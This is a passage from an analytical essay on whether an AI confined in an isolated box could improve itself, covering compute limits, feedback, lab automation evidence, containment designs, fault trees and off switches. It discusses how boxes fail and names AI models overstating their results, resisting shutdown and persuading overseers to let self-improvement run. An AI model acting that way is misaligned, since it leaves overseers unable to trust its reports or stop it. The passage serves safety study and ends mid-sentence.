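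They also suggest why real research might not be like this. Companies may have found methods that suit large machines because they were buying large machines. They had little reason to look for methods that would keep improving a model of fixed size. A system told to improve itself on fixed compute would have a strong reason to look for such methods, and might find different ones. Academic researchers, who have far fewer chips than companies, already do this to some extent.

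Some evidence suggests that small-scale research can achieve a lot. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 over the following seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, for a model that companies no longer had any commercial reason to build. But these gains reduced the training time needed to reach an old level of ability. A boxed system would also need to reach new levels with the same compute, which is harder.

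Epoch AI doubts that many powerful methods that work with fixed compute remain undiscovered, since human researchers would probably have found some by now. This is a reasonable argument against easy discoveries, but it is weaker evidence about what millions of AIs doing research might find, particularly if the human researchers were mostly looking elsewhere.

### Why the ceiling might be high

Forethought argues that the ρ of factories is a poor guide to AI research. The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many thousands. The studies also measure short-term effects. When workers suddenly outnumber machines, a factory can't use them well at first, but over the years people invent ways of working that suit the new balance. AI researchers who think very quickly might reorganise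 their research in days or weeks.

The factory studies also account for extra workers but not for better ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its average. Better researchers choose better experiments, so they learn more from the same machines. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this skill in language models, calls it a "compute efficiency multiplier". AI systems may already be good at it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time.

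Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. A ρ of −0.4 implies that unlimited superhuman researchers could not make today's software progress even six times as fast. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones sooner, speed up every program involved, and work on scaffolds and data, which need fewer large training runs. A washing machine factory has no comparable options. Only one of these routes has to work, but in the formula every route needs compute.

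One of Forethought's arguments fails inside a box. Forethought argues that with enough AI researchers, some could do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so thinking could in principle replace compute completely. In a box, the AI researchers run on the same computers that would run the experiment, and doing the arithmetic by thinking would use far more compute than running the experiment.

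Perhaps only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful. Forethought replies that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good point, but it has two weaknesses. A single company can keep running as many large experiments by spending more, even while the world's total falls. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured progress would have continued anyway as training runs grew, so its steadiness is weak evidence about whether researchers were short of experiments.

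Critics have also asked what the formula implies about the past. Since the early 2010s, the compute available for AI experiments has grown far faster than the number of researchers. If ρ were well below zero, companies should have too few people to use all that compute, and additional compute should be nearly worthless to them. Yet they are still buying as much as they can. This is strong evidence against a very negative ρ if the input is raw compute, but much weaker evidence if the real input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown in the same way.

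Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In the table above, values in this range give fairly similar results for a hundredfold increase in labour but very different ones for a millionfold increase. If the guess is right, limited compute would be a minor problem at the start of an explosion and possibly a severe one later.

Despite these disagreements, the published forecasts are close. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software could make training 100,000 times as efficient within a year without new hardware. Epoch AI's essay gives about 15% for a gain of that size. That is a high bar, equal to roughly ten years of software progress if efficiency triples each year, or five years if it grows tenfold each year. An AI in a box could fall far short of it and still produce a much more capable system.

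### How near is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for ρ. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is sufficient to make progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. This happens, in their model, if the product of three numbers is above 1:

(returns to research effort) × (how much research effort rises with AI capability) × (how much capability rises with software efficiency) > 1.

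They put the first number at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, so the second has to be above 1/6.5, which gives their threshold of 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

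Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The best models had gained 16 points by then, and ln(4)/16 is about 0.09. With that figure, the product is a little under 0.6. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the loop may have been weaker still, but they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

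A shortage of experiments would lower the second number. As labour becomes plentiful but compute does not, each gain in capability adds less to research effort, so the product could rise above 1 for a while and then fall back. For the same reason, a product measured at a company still buying chips would probably be too high for a box.

An experiment by METR shows how quickly extra thinking can lose its value. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked hard to optimise. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may make progress for longer. The agents' budget covered experiments as well as thinking, so they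 may have stalled because they ran out of ideas rather than compute.

### An experiment that could settle it

More statistics on past spending are unlikely to resolve the dispute, because companies increased staff, compute and model size at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, using AI agents instead of human researchers to keep the cost down.

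The most useful version of this experiment for understanding a box would give every team the same machines for experiments, but vary the number of AI researchers per team from one to a hundred. The researchers would run on separate machines, so that their thinking didn't use up the experimental compute. Some teams would be allowed to test their ideas only on models a thousandth the size of the final one, and others on models up to a tenth its size. At the end, the organisers would train a full-size model with each team's best method.

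If the teams limited to small models did nearly as well, experiments would not have to be near the frontier, and better software could keep increasing the number a box could run. The effect of team size would give an estimate of ρ. With equal weights on labour and compute, a hundred times the labour should speed up progress about fourfold if ρ is −0.4, tenfold if it is 0, and thirtyfold if it is 0.5.

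Values of ρ just below zero would be hard to tell apart from zero. At −0.1, the predicted speed-up is 7.7, which is close enough to 10 that ordinary variation between teams could hide the difference. That difference matters because there is a ceiling when ρ is −0.1 but not when it is 0. An experiment of this size could show whether a box would slow down early, but not whether it would slow down after labour had grown a millionfold.

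It would also be expensive, because training full-size models for every team would take as much compute as several frontier training runs, which only a few companies could afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would only be opinions, and would only cover a doubling, but they would come from people who decide every week which experiments to run.

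## What would a confined system still need from people and the outside world?

A sealed box would cut off more than new computing power. AI companies also get a steady flow of new text, laboratory results, customer complaints and other people's discoveries, and their staff decide what to do with it all. A system that could not manage without these would not get far in a box, even with plenty of machines. They differ greatly, though, in how much they matter.

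### Electricity and repairs

Every data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all three. Large AI training runs also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. But staff had to do substantial work to fix the problem only three times, because software handled the rest.

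If nobody repaired anything and a tenth of the working chips in a box failed each year, about 59% (0.9⁵) would still work after five years. If better software kept doubling the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, about three weeks of progress would make up for a year of chip failures. A broken cooling pump or transformer would be more serious, because it could stop the whole site at once.

The people who do this work keep the machines running, but they don't make the discoveries. A technician who replaces a dead chip gives the system no information about how to train a better model. People could therefore stop the process by withholding electricity or repairs, but that doesn't mean that the process needs their ideas. The other items on the list, by contrast, all involve information or judgement that the system might be unable to produce for itself.

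### The last delivery of data

Operators could store a huge amount of text in the box before closing it. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which at roughly four bytes each would take up 60 terabytes and fit on a few large hard disks. The system would lack anything written after the box was closed.

Companies outside the box may not have much of a data advantage for long. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to sustain even the present pace of AI progress, and that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. Cunningham and colleagues list several researchers who think a lack of good data could hold AI back, but also cite an argument that most algorithmic improvements get more out of the same data. If that is right, a fixed library would become more useful as the system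 improved.

A boxed system would still miss out on other people's discoveries. One company published the transformer, and other companies then built on it. A team cut off from outside research would have had to invent it alone. The system's knowledge of the world would also go out of date. A model sealed in January 2020 would have known almost nothing about Covid-19, no matter how long it reasoned.

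### Why a computer can check a proof but not a medicine

A system can easily practise mathematics and programming in a box because the programs that check its answers can run there too. A proof checker such as Lean needs only the proof and a file of fixed rules to test each step against. Checking an answer also usually takes far less compute than finding one, so the system can keep learning from its successes for as long as it has compute.

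Even in mathematics and programming, automatic checks give a boxed system incomplete feedback. They can show that a proof is valid or that a program meets its specification, but not whether the theorem is worth proving or whether anyone would want to use the program. The system could get very good at mathematics and still waste a lot of time on theorems that nobody cares about.

In biology, nobody has a complete set of rules to put in the file. Whether a compound cures a disease depends on what it does in a living body, and a simulator contains only what people already know or what the system can work out from old data. Suppose that one compound in 1,000 works, and that a simulator approves 90% of the compounds that work and 5% of those that don't. Given 100,000 compounds, it approves

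90 that work + 4,995 that don't = 5,085,

so fewer than 2% of the approved compounds work. A laboratory could test all 5,085 and find the 90. A system without a laboratory could run the simulator on millions more compounds, but the proportion would stay the same. If it searched for the highest possible score, it might do worse, because many of the top compounds would be ones that the simulator was wrong about.

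A system can learn a lot from old data, though. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on about 170,000 shapes that biologists had worked out over half a century. Existing records probably contain more patterns like this, and a boxed system could look for them. Once it had found them, it would need new measurements.

The same problem arises outside medicine. Developers of plant-based food have no quick way to calculate whether a product tastes like meat or milk, so they have to pay panels of people to eat it. *TasteBench*, a benchmark for predicting how food tastes, was created to address this problem and draws on more than 21,000 such evaluations of 215 foods.

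Predicting what people will do is harder still, because people change. A boxed system could practise on history, using records from before a given date to predict what happened after it. But there have been few elections or wars to practise on, and the system may already have read how they turned out. It could also simulate people, but language models are not reliable at this. When researchers had models answer a survey about the arts as if they were particular respondents, the simulated people liked far more things than the real ones did. Without new surveys, a boxed system would have trouble finding such errors.

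AI research is more like programming than biology, because everything it studies can be in the box. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI agents can change a training method, observe the result, and identify which changes speed up their own progress. They need compute to do this, but not access to the outside world.

They can only select for abilities that they can measure, however. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with improving algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. In their model, the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones keeping up. A box would probably widen the gap:

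| Ability | Where the feedback comes from | Prospects in a sealed box |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checkers | Could grow a great deal |
| Programming | Running the program | Could grow a great deal, where tests capture the aim |
| AI research | Training and testing models | Could grow, as far as compute allows |
| Engineering | Simulators, then real prototypes | Could grow where the physics is well understood |
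| Biology and medicine | Laboratories and patients | Would lag once the old data ran out |
| Predicting people and events | What actually happens | Would lag, and knowledge would go out of date |

The abilities at the bottom of the table would also improve. For example, a system that reasoned better would learn more from existing medical papers. Its operators could run experiments at its request and report the results, but its progress in medicine would then depend on how fast laboratory staff could work.

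### How much of AI research do people still do?

The right feedback is useful only if the system can do the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides the most direct evidence of how much research AI does. Chan and colleagues report its estimate that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

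That figure does not mean a quarter of Anthropic's research could have gone on in a box. People still supervised the work and presumably set many of its goals. The remaining 74% of the work may include most of the hard parts. Models might also rate one another's work too generously, although Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators verify measurements like this one.

METR, an outside organization, has tried to measure the effect on progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed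 that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4 times.

Based on these numbers, AI seems to contribute more than the work it leads. If people did as much as before and Claude added enough to make up 26% of the total, the total would be about 1.35 times as large (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's estimate is higher, even without the part that METR did not attribute to AI. Most likely, AI also speeds up the work that people lead. A sealed system would have no use for that kind of help because it would have nobody to help.

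Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Some of the human work is keeping up with the AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck.

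In a sealed box, nobody would have to read the output, so human reading would no longer be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost, but note that a company may still employ people for other reasons. Staff who only approve good work slow the process down, and a boxed system could do without them, but it would be harder to replace staff who catch serious mistakes.

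### Better than the experts, with a score to aim at

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which involves deciding what to do. AI systems are clearly good at engineering. Two October 2026 tests of their research ability had quite different results.

The more favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of "research taste". The model being tested chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, runs the experiments. This separates judgement from programming skill. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human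 attempt on each task as the standard.

The multiplier compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

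The models had a quick and accurate score for every attempt, which real research rarely offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score in versions of four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had a score to work with. Without the score, Opus 5.0 often built its own test from public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden one. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data as a test, which often gave misleading results. In a box, a model could use only the datasets already there. All the models in TasteVal had internet access, so their results may overstate what they could do in isolation.

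Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the final submissions. It found none with an important component missing from the published literature. Most followed a known recipe or combined known methods. The human results contained no inventions either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent much.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its mistakes. Any method that improved a model as much would count. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the paper. Two newer models did better but still fell short,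 even though they already knew about the method.

This result is much worse than TasteVal's, but the standard was also much harder. Epoch AI compared the agents with a published method that worked, which leaves out researchers whose other ideas failed and went unpublished. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The comparison also covers only one method, and the agents might do better or worse on another.

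Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that did badly in Epoch AI's experiment, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests. But the feedback available would also lead us to expect these results. The models beat experts when they had a fixed problem and a score to improve, and did much worse when they had to find a new approach.

### Real improvements and lucky ones

A boxed system would have to decide for itself which of its results were real. Two training runs with the same method usually give slightly different scores, because training involves random choices. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the system tries 100 changes that have no effect. The best of them will score about 2.5 points above average. A system that didn't allow for chance would adopt that change and repeat the mistake in the next round.

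The best human experts in TasteVal measured the variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. In Epoch AI's test, the models' reports also overstated what they had achieved. A colleague at a company might notice such a mistake, but in a box it could become part of every later version.

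A model could easily learn to repeat its experiments, so this weakness may not last. But repetition uses compute. To detect a real improvement of half a point against the same variation, the system would need about 32 runs of each version for the gain to be at least twice its standard error. A system confined to a few machines might have to ignore small improvements, even though AI progress has often come from combining many of them.

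A few repeated runs also can't settle which research project is worth starting. Anthropic tests this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In each pair, the model has to choose the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic took several steps to get consistent answers, but still estimated that human researchers would agree with them only 77% of the time. So people outside the box would not always have the right answer. A boxed system might do well enough by starting several projects and dropping the ones that went badly, if it had the resources for the experiments.

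### The last tenth of the work

Many research tasks are still too hard for AI to do well. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. When people have to finish the work, the part left to them can affect the speed of research more than the part the models complete.

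Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people do a share *h* of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as people would, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If people keep 10% of the work and AI does the other 90% ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does its share instantly, research goes only 10 times as fast, or 100 times if people keep only 1%. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research the most.

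Real research is less rigid than this, because people can change how they work when some tasks become much quicker. But much of the speedup can still be lost. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that if researchers worked about five times as fast, overall AI progress would only double.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply to this objection in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* According to Chan and colleagues' summary, they found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite the bottlenecks. The limit on the speedup in Amdahl's law is fixed only while the human share of the work is fixed. If that share fell from 10% to 5% to 2.5% in successive years, the limit would rise from 10 to 20 to 40 times. Research could keep accelerating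 even though people would be the bottleneck in every one of those years.

The reply is weaker for a box, which would not receive the better hardware that the model includes. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest. A box would also have no people to do the remaining tenth of the work. If the AI could do that tenth at a fifth of human speed, and the rest instantly, research would go twice as fast as it does with people alone. If it could not do an essential task at all, research would stop unless the system found a way around it.

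A company can have people do the tasks its AI can't do yet, until the AI learns them. A system that went into a box in 2026 would have to handle those tasks itself, and it would be most likely to succeed at the ones it could practise and check inside the box.

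## What does an AI box prevent, and what does it leave free?

AI box designs differ in how tightly they restrict what goes in and out, but most do little to limit how the system inside changes its own code and weights. The AI could therefore become far more capable even if the box worked as its builders intended.

### What the proposals restrict

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) divides ways of controlling a very capable AI into two kinds. Capability control limits the harm a system can do, for example by running it in a restricted environment or adding a way to shut it down. Motivational control tries to produce a system that doesn't want to do harm. An AI box is a form of capability control, and it is most useful when nobody is sure whether motivational control has worked.

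The most basic proposal is to isolate the AI by running it on machines with no connection to any outside network, perhaps in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. The system then can't send messages, use other computers or download anything. According to *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed isolating the staff as well, in a single international project whose scientists would communicate with the rest of the world only through one carefully vetted channel.

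Even with the network cut off, the operators still have to decide what the system may tell them. They could let it write freely, or only let it choose answers from a list. With four options per question, each answer carries two bits of information. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 56 billion bits, so sending it out at one answer per second would take nearly 900 years. Such a narrow channel is a very good barrier to copying but a much weaker one to influence, because a single bit can matter a great deal if the question is whether a new drug is safe to give to patients.

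Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, note that limiting a system to a few multiple-choice answers would make it much less useful, and also harder to develop and study. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has.)

A looser restriction is to let the system answer questions in words but do nothing else. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call this an Oracle AI, one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and they thought that even this narrow approach presented considerable challenges. An oracle might find an error in the design of a bridge, but people would have to decide what to do about it. The definition doesn't limit what the system does between questions, so an oracle could train a better version of itself and still be an oracle.

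Test environments have a different purpose. Babcock and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to study a system they don't fully understand before anybody uses it. Their container therefore has to keep the system from affecting anything outside the test and let researchers trust what they observe. For researchers to have that trust, the test records must show the computation that actually ran, and the system must have no control over them. Researchers should also be able to repeat a test with the same result and restore the machines to their original state afterwards.

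That last requirement would limit self-improvement, although Babcock and colleagues include it for other reasons. If operators reset a system after each test, erasing every change it has made, its improvements can't accumulate across tests. An AI box that runs for years without a reset doesn't prevent them from accumulating.

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light measures are about as much trouble as using a software library, and an off button within easy reach is even less. Medium ones noticeably slow the system or its development, and heavy ones make the system much less useful. They thought light containment was enough for the AI research of 2016, but unlikely to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

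Developers have since built such systems, and they often run them in sandboxes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes this as a common pattern across different uses. Agents that operate computers practise on virtual desktops, and agents that control robots practise mostly in simulators. The sandbox limits the damage from failures and gives the agents the feedback they learn from, so the same environment can both restrict a system and help it improve.

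### Two things that both have to fail

The difference between restricting a system's effects and restricting its growth is clearest in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to study accidents, such as those at nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, and the events that could lead to it go underneath. An AND gate means all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

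Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a scenario in which an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, meaning significantly more intelligent than people in all respects, and then takes control from humanity with catastrophic results. An AND gate joins six conditions:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
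2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

If any one of these is missing, this catastrophe doesn't happen. The tree doesn't cover other dangers, such as people misusing a system that stays in its box.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" broadly, to include takeoff limits as well as measures that restrict what a superintelligence can do to the world. The third condition therefore has two branches. Takeoff limits have to fail, so that the AI becomes superintelligent, and then the containment of that superintelligence has to fail too. (One sentence in the paper joins the branches with "or", but the next explains that both failures are necessary.) In terms of probability,

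P(containment fails) = P(takeoff limits fail) × P(superintelligence containment fails, once they have).

Suppose a box has a 70% chance of holding a superintelligence, an illustrative figure. With no takeoff limit, the first factor is 1 and the chance of failure is 30%. If the developers add a takeoff limit that works half the time, the chance of failure falls to 15%. They could get the same reduction by improving the box until it held 85% of the time, but then they would be relying entirely on the box to hold a superintelligence.

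In Barrett and Baum's tree, a box without a separate takeoff limit reduces only the chance that a superintelligence gets control of the world. It doesn't stop the AI from becoming superintelligent, which is the tree's first branch. Barrett and Baum list three things that could drive a takeoff: more hardware, better hardware and better software. Each could work quickly or slowly, which gives six routes. OR gates join the six, so takeoff limits fail if even one route stays open. A box closes the routes that need new hardware if nobody delivers machines to it, but it leaves both software routes open. If it contains a large computing overhang, it also leaves open a fast takeoff on the machines already inside.

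A box with very few machines might accidentally act as a takeoff limit by leaving too little compute for a software takeoff. But the operators could not count on this, because they would have to know in advance how much an AI could do with those machines.

A box is only one of the measures that Barrett and Baum put on the superintelligence branch. They use "confinement" for restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software, and "enforcement" for other AI systems keeping the AI from gaining control. Enforcement needs other systems that are able and willing to do this, so it might not help with the first superintelligence. They suggest that enhancing people's abilities could also help, but mainly if takeoff were slow enough for people to keep up.

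### What the walls stop

The table lists what an ordinary isolated box would and would not block, provided the box holds. That may become less likely as the system inside grows more capable.

| | Does the box block it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more hardware | Yes | Operators deliver no new machines |
| Getting new data | Mostly | Operators bring in no files, though their questions contain some information |
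| Acting directly on the world | Yes | The system has no network connection, robots or laboratory equipment |
| Copying itself elsewhere | Yes | Operators keep outputs small and carry no programs out |
| Finding better algorithms | No | The system has enough compute to test them |
| Making better use of its machines | No | There is waste left to remove |
| Practising on exercises it invents | No | A program in the box can check the answers |
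| Influencing people through its answers | No | What people ask, and what they do with the replies |

A box can block only what crosses its boundary, so it doesn't stop an AI from developing better algorithms inside. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, concludes that theory permits only "bounded self-refinement" without new resources from outside. Open-ended improvement would need continued access to data, compute or an environment to learn from, or else some ingredient that current systems lack. This conclusion rests partly on a proof that, under certain modelling assumptions, a program can't reach a higher class of computation through any finite number of changes to itself.

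The proof rules out a boxed system becoming able to solve problems that no ordinary program can solve, but it doesn't rule out the system becoming better than people at everything people do. In the theory of computation, programs in the same class can differ enormously in ability. A pocket calculator program and a program that beats the world champion at Go both run on ordinary computers, and neither needs a higher class than the other.

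The last row of the table differs from the others because operators allow this influence on purpose. They keep a boxed system because they want its answers. If it designs a working drug that doctors use, it could change millions of lives without acting outside the box. Its influence grows as its answers get better, because people will ask it about more things and check its replies less.

The system's answers can also undo some of the other restrictions if people act on them. If the system designs a faster chip, and the company manufactures it and installs it in the box, the system has better hardware even though nothing entered or left the box without permission.

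### Needing no help and being unstoppable

An AI's ability to improve itself without human help doesn't mean that nobody could stop it, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. An AI in a box stops improving if its operators cut the power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the failure of human intervention as a separate step on the way to a catastrophe. Even if an AI can improve on its own, it would take a separate argument to show that people would fail to interrupt it.

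If people do nothing, a system that needs a person to supply each new idea stops, but one that needs only electricity keeps running through nights, weekends and any period when its operators are distracted or disagree. Someone has to decide to stop it. Operators could reverse this by having the power switch off automatically unless somebody renewed it, say, every week. They would then have to keep deciding to continue, although they might come to renew it out of habit.

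The switch is useful only if the operators notice that something is wrong. How hard this is depends partly on the generation time. Suppose they examine the system once a week. If its ability doubles every three months, it will be about 5% more capable each time they look. If its ability doubles every two days, it will be about 11 times as capable, and they may learn little from the tests they designed last week. Babcock and colleagues would add automatic checks that shut the system down without waiting for a person if it appears to be doing something it shouldn't.

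Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one so rapid that it leaves no opportunity for human intervention. Even if a box does nothing to slow the improvement, it is worth having because it may let people intervene after the takeoff. An AI that became superintelligent over a weekend could already be acting in the world by Monday if nothing contained it. If a box had held, the operators who came in on Monday would have missed the takeoff but could still intervene.

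The operators also have to choose to act. They can switch off a system without understanding it, and in this respect stopping an AI is much easier than steering one. But they need to believe they have a reason to stop it, and the AI may be better able than any person to explain what is happening in the box. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers a process in which AI does all the work while people only supply hardware or approve each step. Conitzer warns that people could lose the ability to follow the process and let it run because the AI argues that it is safe.

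Conitzer compares human oversight of AI to a judge deciding whether to release somebody on bail, and asks whether the judge would ever overrule a computer program that labels the person "high-risk" without much explanation. The judge has years of experience with such cases, and the program is fairly simple. An engineer who has to approve a superhuman AI's plan for an even more capable successor is in a far weaker position. Human approval of every step therefore shows that somebody could have stopped the process, but not that they were likely to.

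The operators may have other reasons to keep the system running. It might be earning money or designing useful medicines, and switching it off would mean losing those benefits to avoid an uncertain danger. They might also fear that a rival will get ahead. Conitzer describes an event in October 2026 where some participants compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would do better if neither did. If every company would prefer that nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each would rather start than be the only one that didn't, a company may leave its system running for the same reason. Other participants thought the comparison was wrong. Whether it fits depends on how bad each company thinks the outcome would be, because a company that expected its own system to cause a disaster would gain nothing by being first.

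The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that switching off a simulation could amount to killing the systems in it if they were conscious. He suggested slowing the simulation down instead, to give people time to think. If a boxed AI's machines ran at a hundredth of their normal speed, a doubling that normally took two days would take more than six months.

The off switch is still useful. It lets the operators cut the power, but its value for safety depends on whether they would do so. Babcock and colleagues add that an AI that understood its situation might try to prevent a shutdown, so the equipment needs protection too.

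### Impossible, or at least pointless

Chalmers also gave the best-known argument against relying on boxes. He imagined developers creating AI inside a virtual world from which nothing could leak out, and called the ideal a "leakproof singularity". He argued that a truly leakproof version would be "impossible, or at least pointless".

An AI box can't be both useful and perfectly leakproof. To be useful or even interesting, a system has to affect the people outside, who must at least be able to observe it. But as soon as they observe it, information has left the box and can affect what they do. If no information ever came out, the box would be perfectly safe, but the system inside would be useless to the people who built it.

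Chalmers thought the information going into the box mattered as well. A system that knows a lot about people can better predict and influence them, so the ideal box would also contain as little information about us as possible. This condition is harder to meet now than when Chalmers wrote about it in 2010, because today's language models learn most of what they know from human writing. A system like AlphaGo Zero could still be kept in a box with no information about people, but a model trained on internet text would already contain that information.

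The dilemma is sound, but it rules out only a perfect box. Prisons, bank vaults and disease laboratories all let some things in and out, and people still find them worth building. Chalmers accepted this. He doubted that any virtual world could hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, but he thought the prospects were better with earlier systems, and that developers would probably get at least an initial period to observe them. He considered starting an AI in a virtual world almost certainly safer than giving it a physical body from the beginning.

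Babcock and colleagues defend imperfect boxes in a similar way. They note that the strictest proposals seem too burdensome for developers in a competitive field to adopt, and argue that less burdensome ones could still reduce the risk. A moderately good box in use would prevent more accidents than an excellent one that no company adopts. They hoped that boxes would let developers test systems even as these approached human ability, and find faults before anyone depended on the results.

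Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that testing an AI in a box is circular. Researchers test a system to find out whether it is dangerous, but if it is dangerous enough, the test may be unsafe too. They can reduce the problem by starting with weaker systems and moving on to stronger ones only when the results are good. This works best if ability rises in small steps between tests. It is harder if a system improves itself during the test, because the system at the end may not be the one the researchers decided was safe to examine.

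A box can also provide time. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) describes the risk as a race in which society has to develop safety measures before it develops superintelligence. Two years in a box would be very useful if researchers used the time to learn how to give the system safe goals, but would do little good if they used it to make the system more capable. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure for superintelligence, but that is a serious criticism of boxing only if nobody is working on a permanent measure.

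A strict box could, however, make it harder to give the AI safe goals. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI might learn what people value by observing and talking to them, much as image-recognition systems learn from large collections of pictures, and that isolation would limit this. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued that a system is less likely to develop in an undesirable direction if it is in contact with many people as it modifies itself. Bostrom's isolated project and Goertzel's open one therefore address different conditions in the fault tree, since isolation makes containment less likely to fail and openness might help people give the AI safe goals.

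Baum and colleagues put numbers on the tree to illustrate how it works. They combined Bostrom's and Goertzel's views according to how plausible they found each argument. This gave a 51% chance that containment fails, a 55% chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals, and a 90.5% chance that the AI doesn't make its own goals safe. Taking the other three conditions as certain, the chance of catastrophe is

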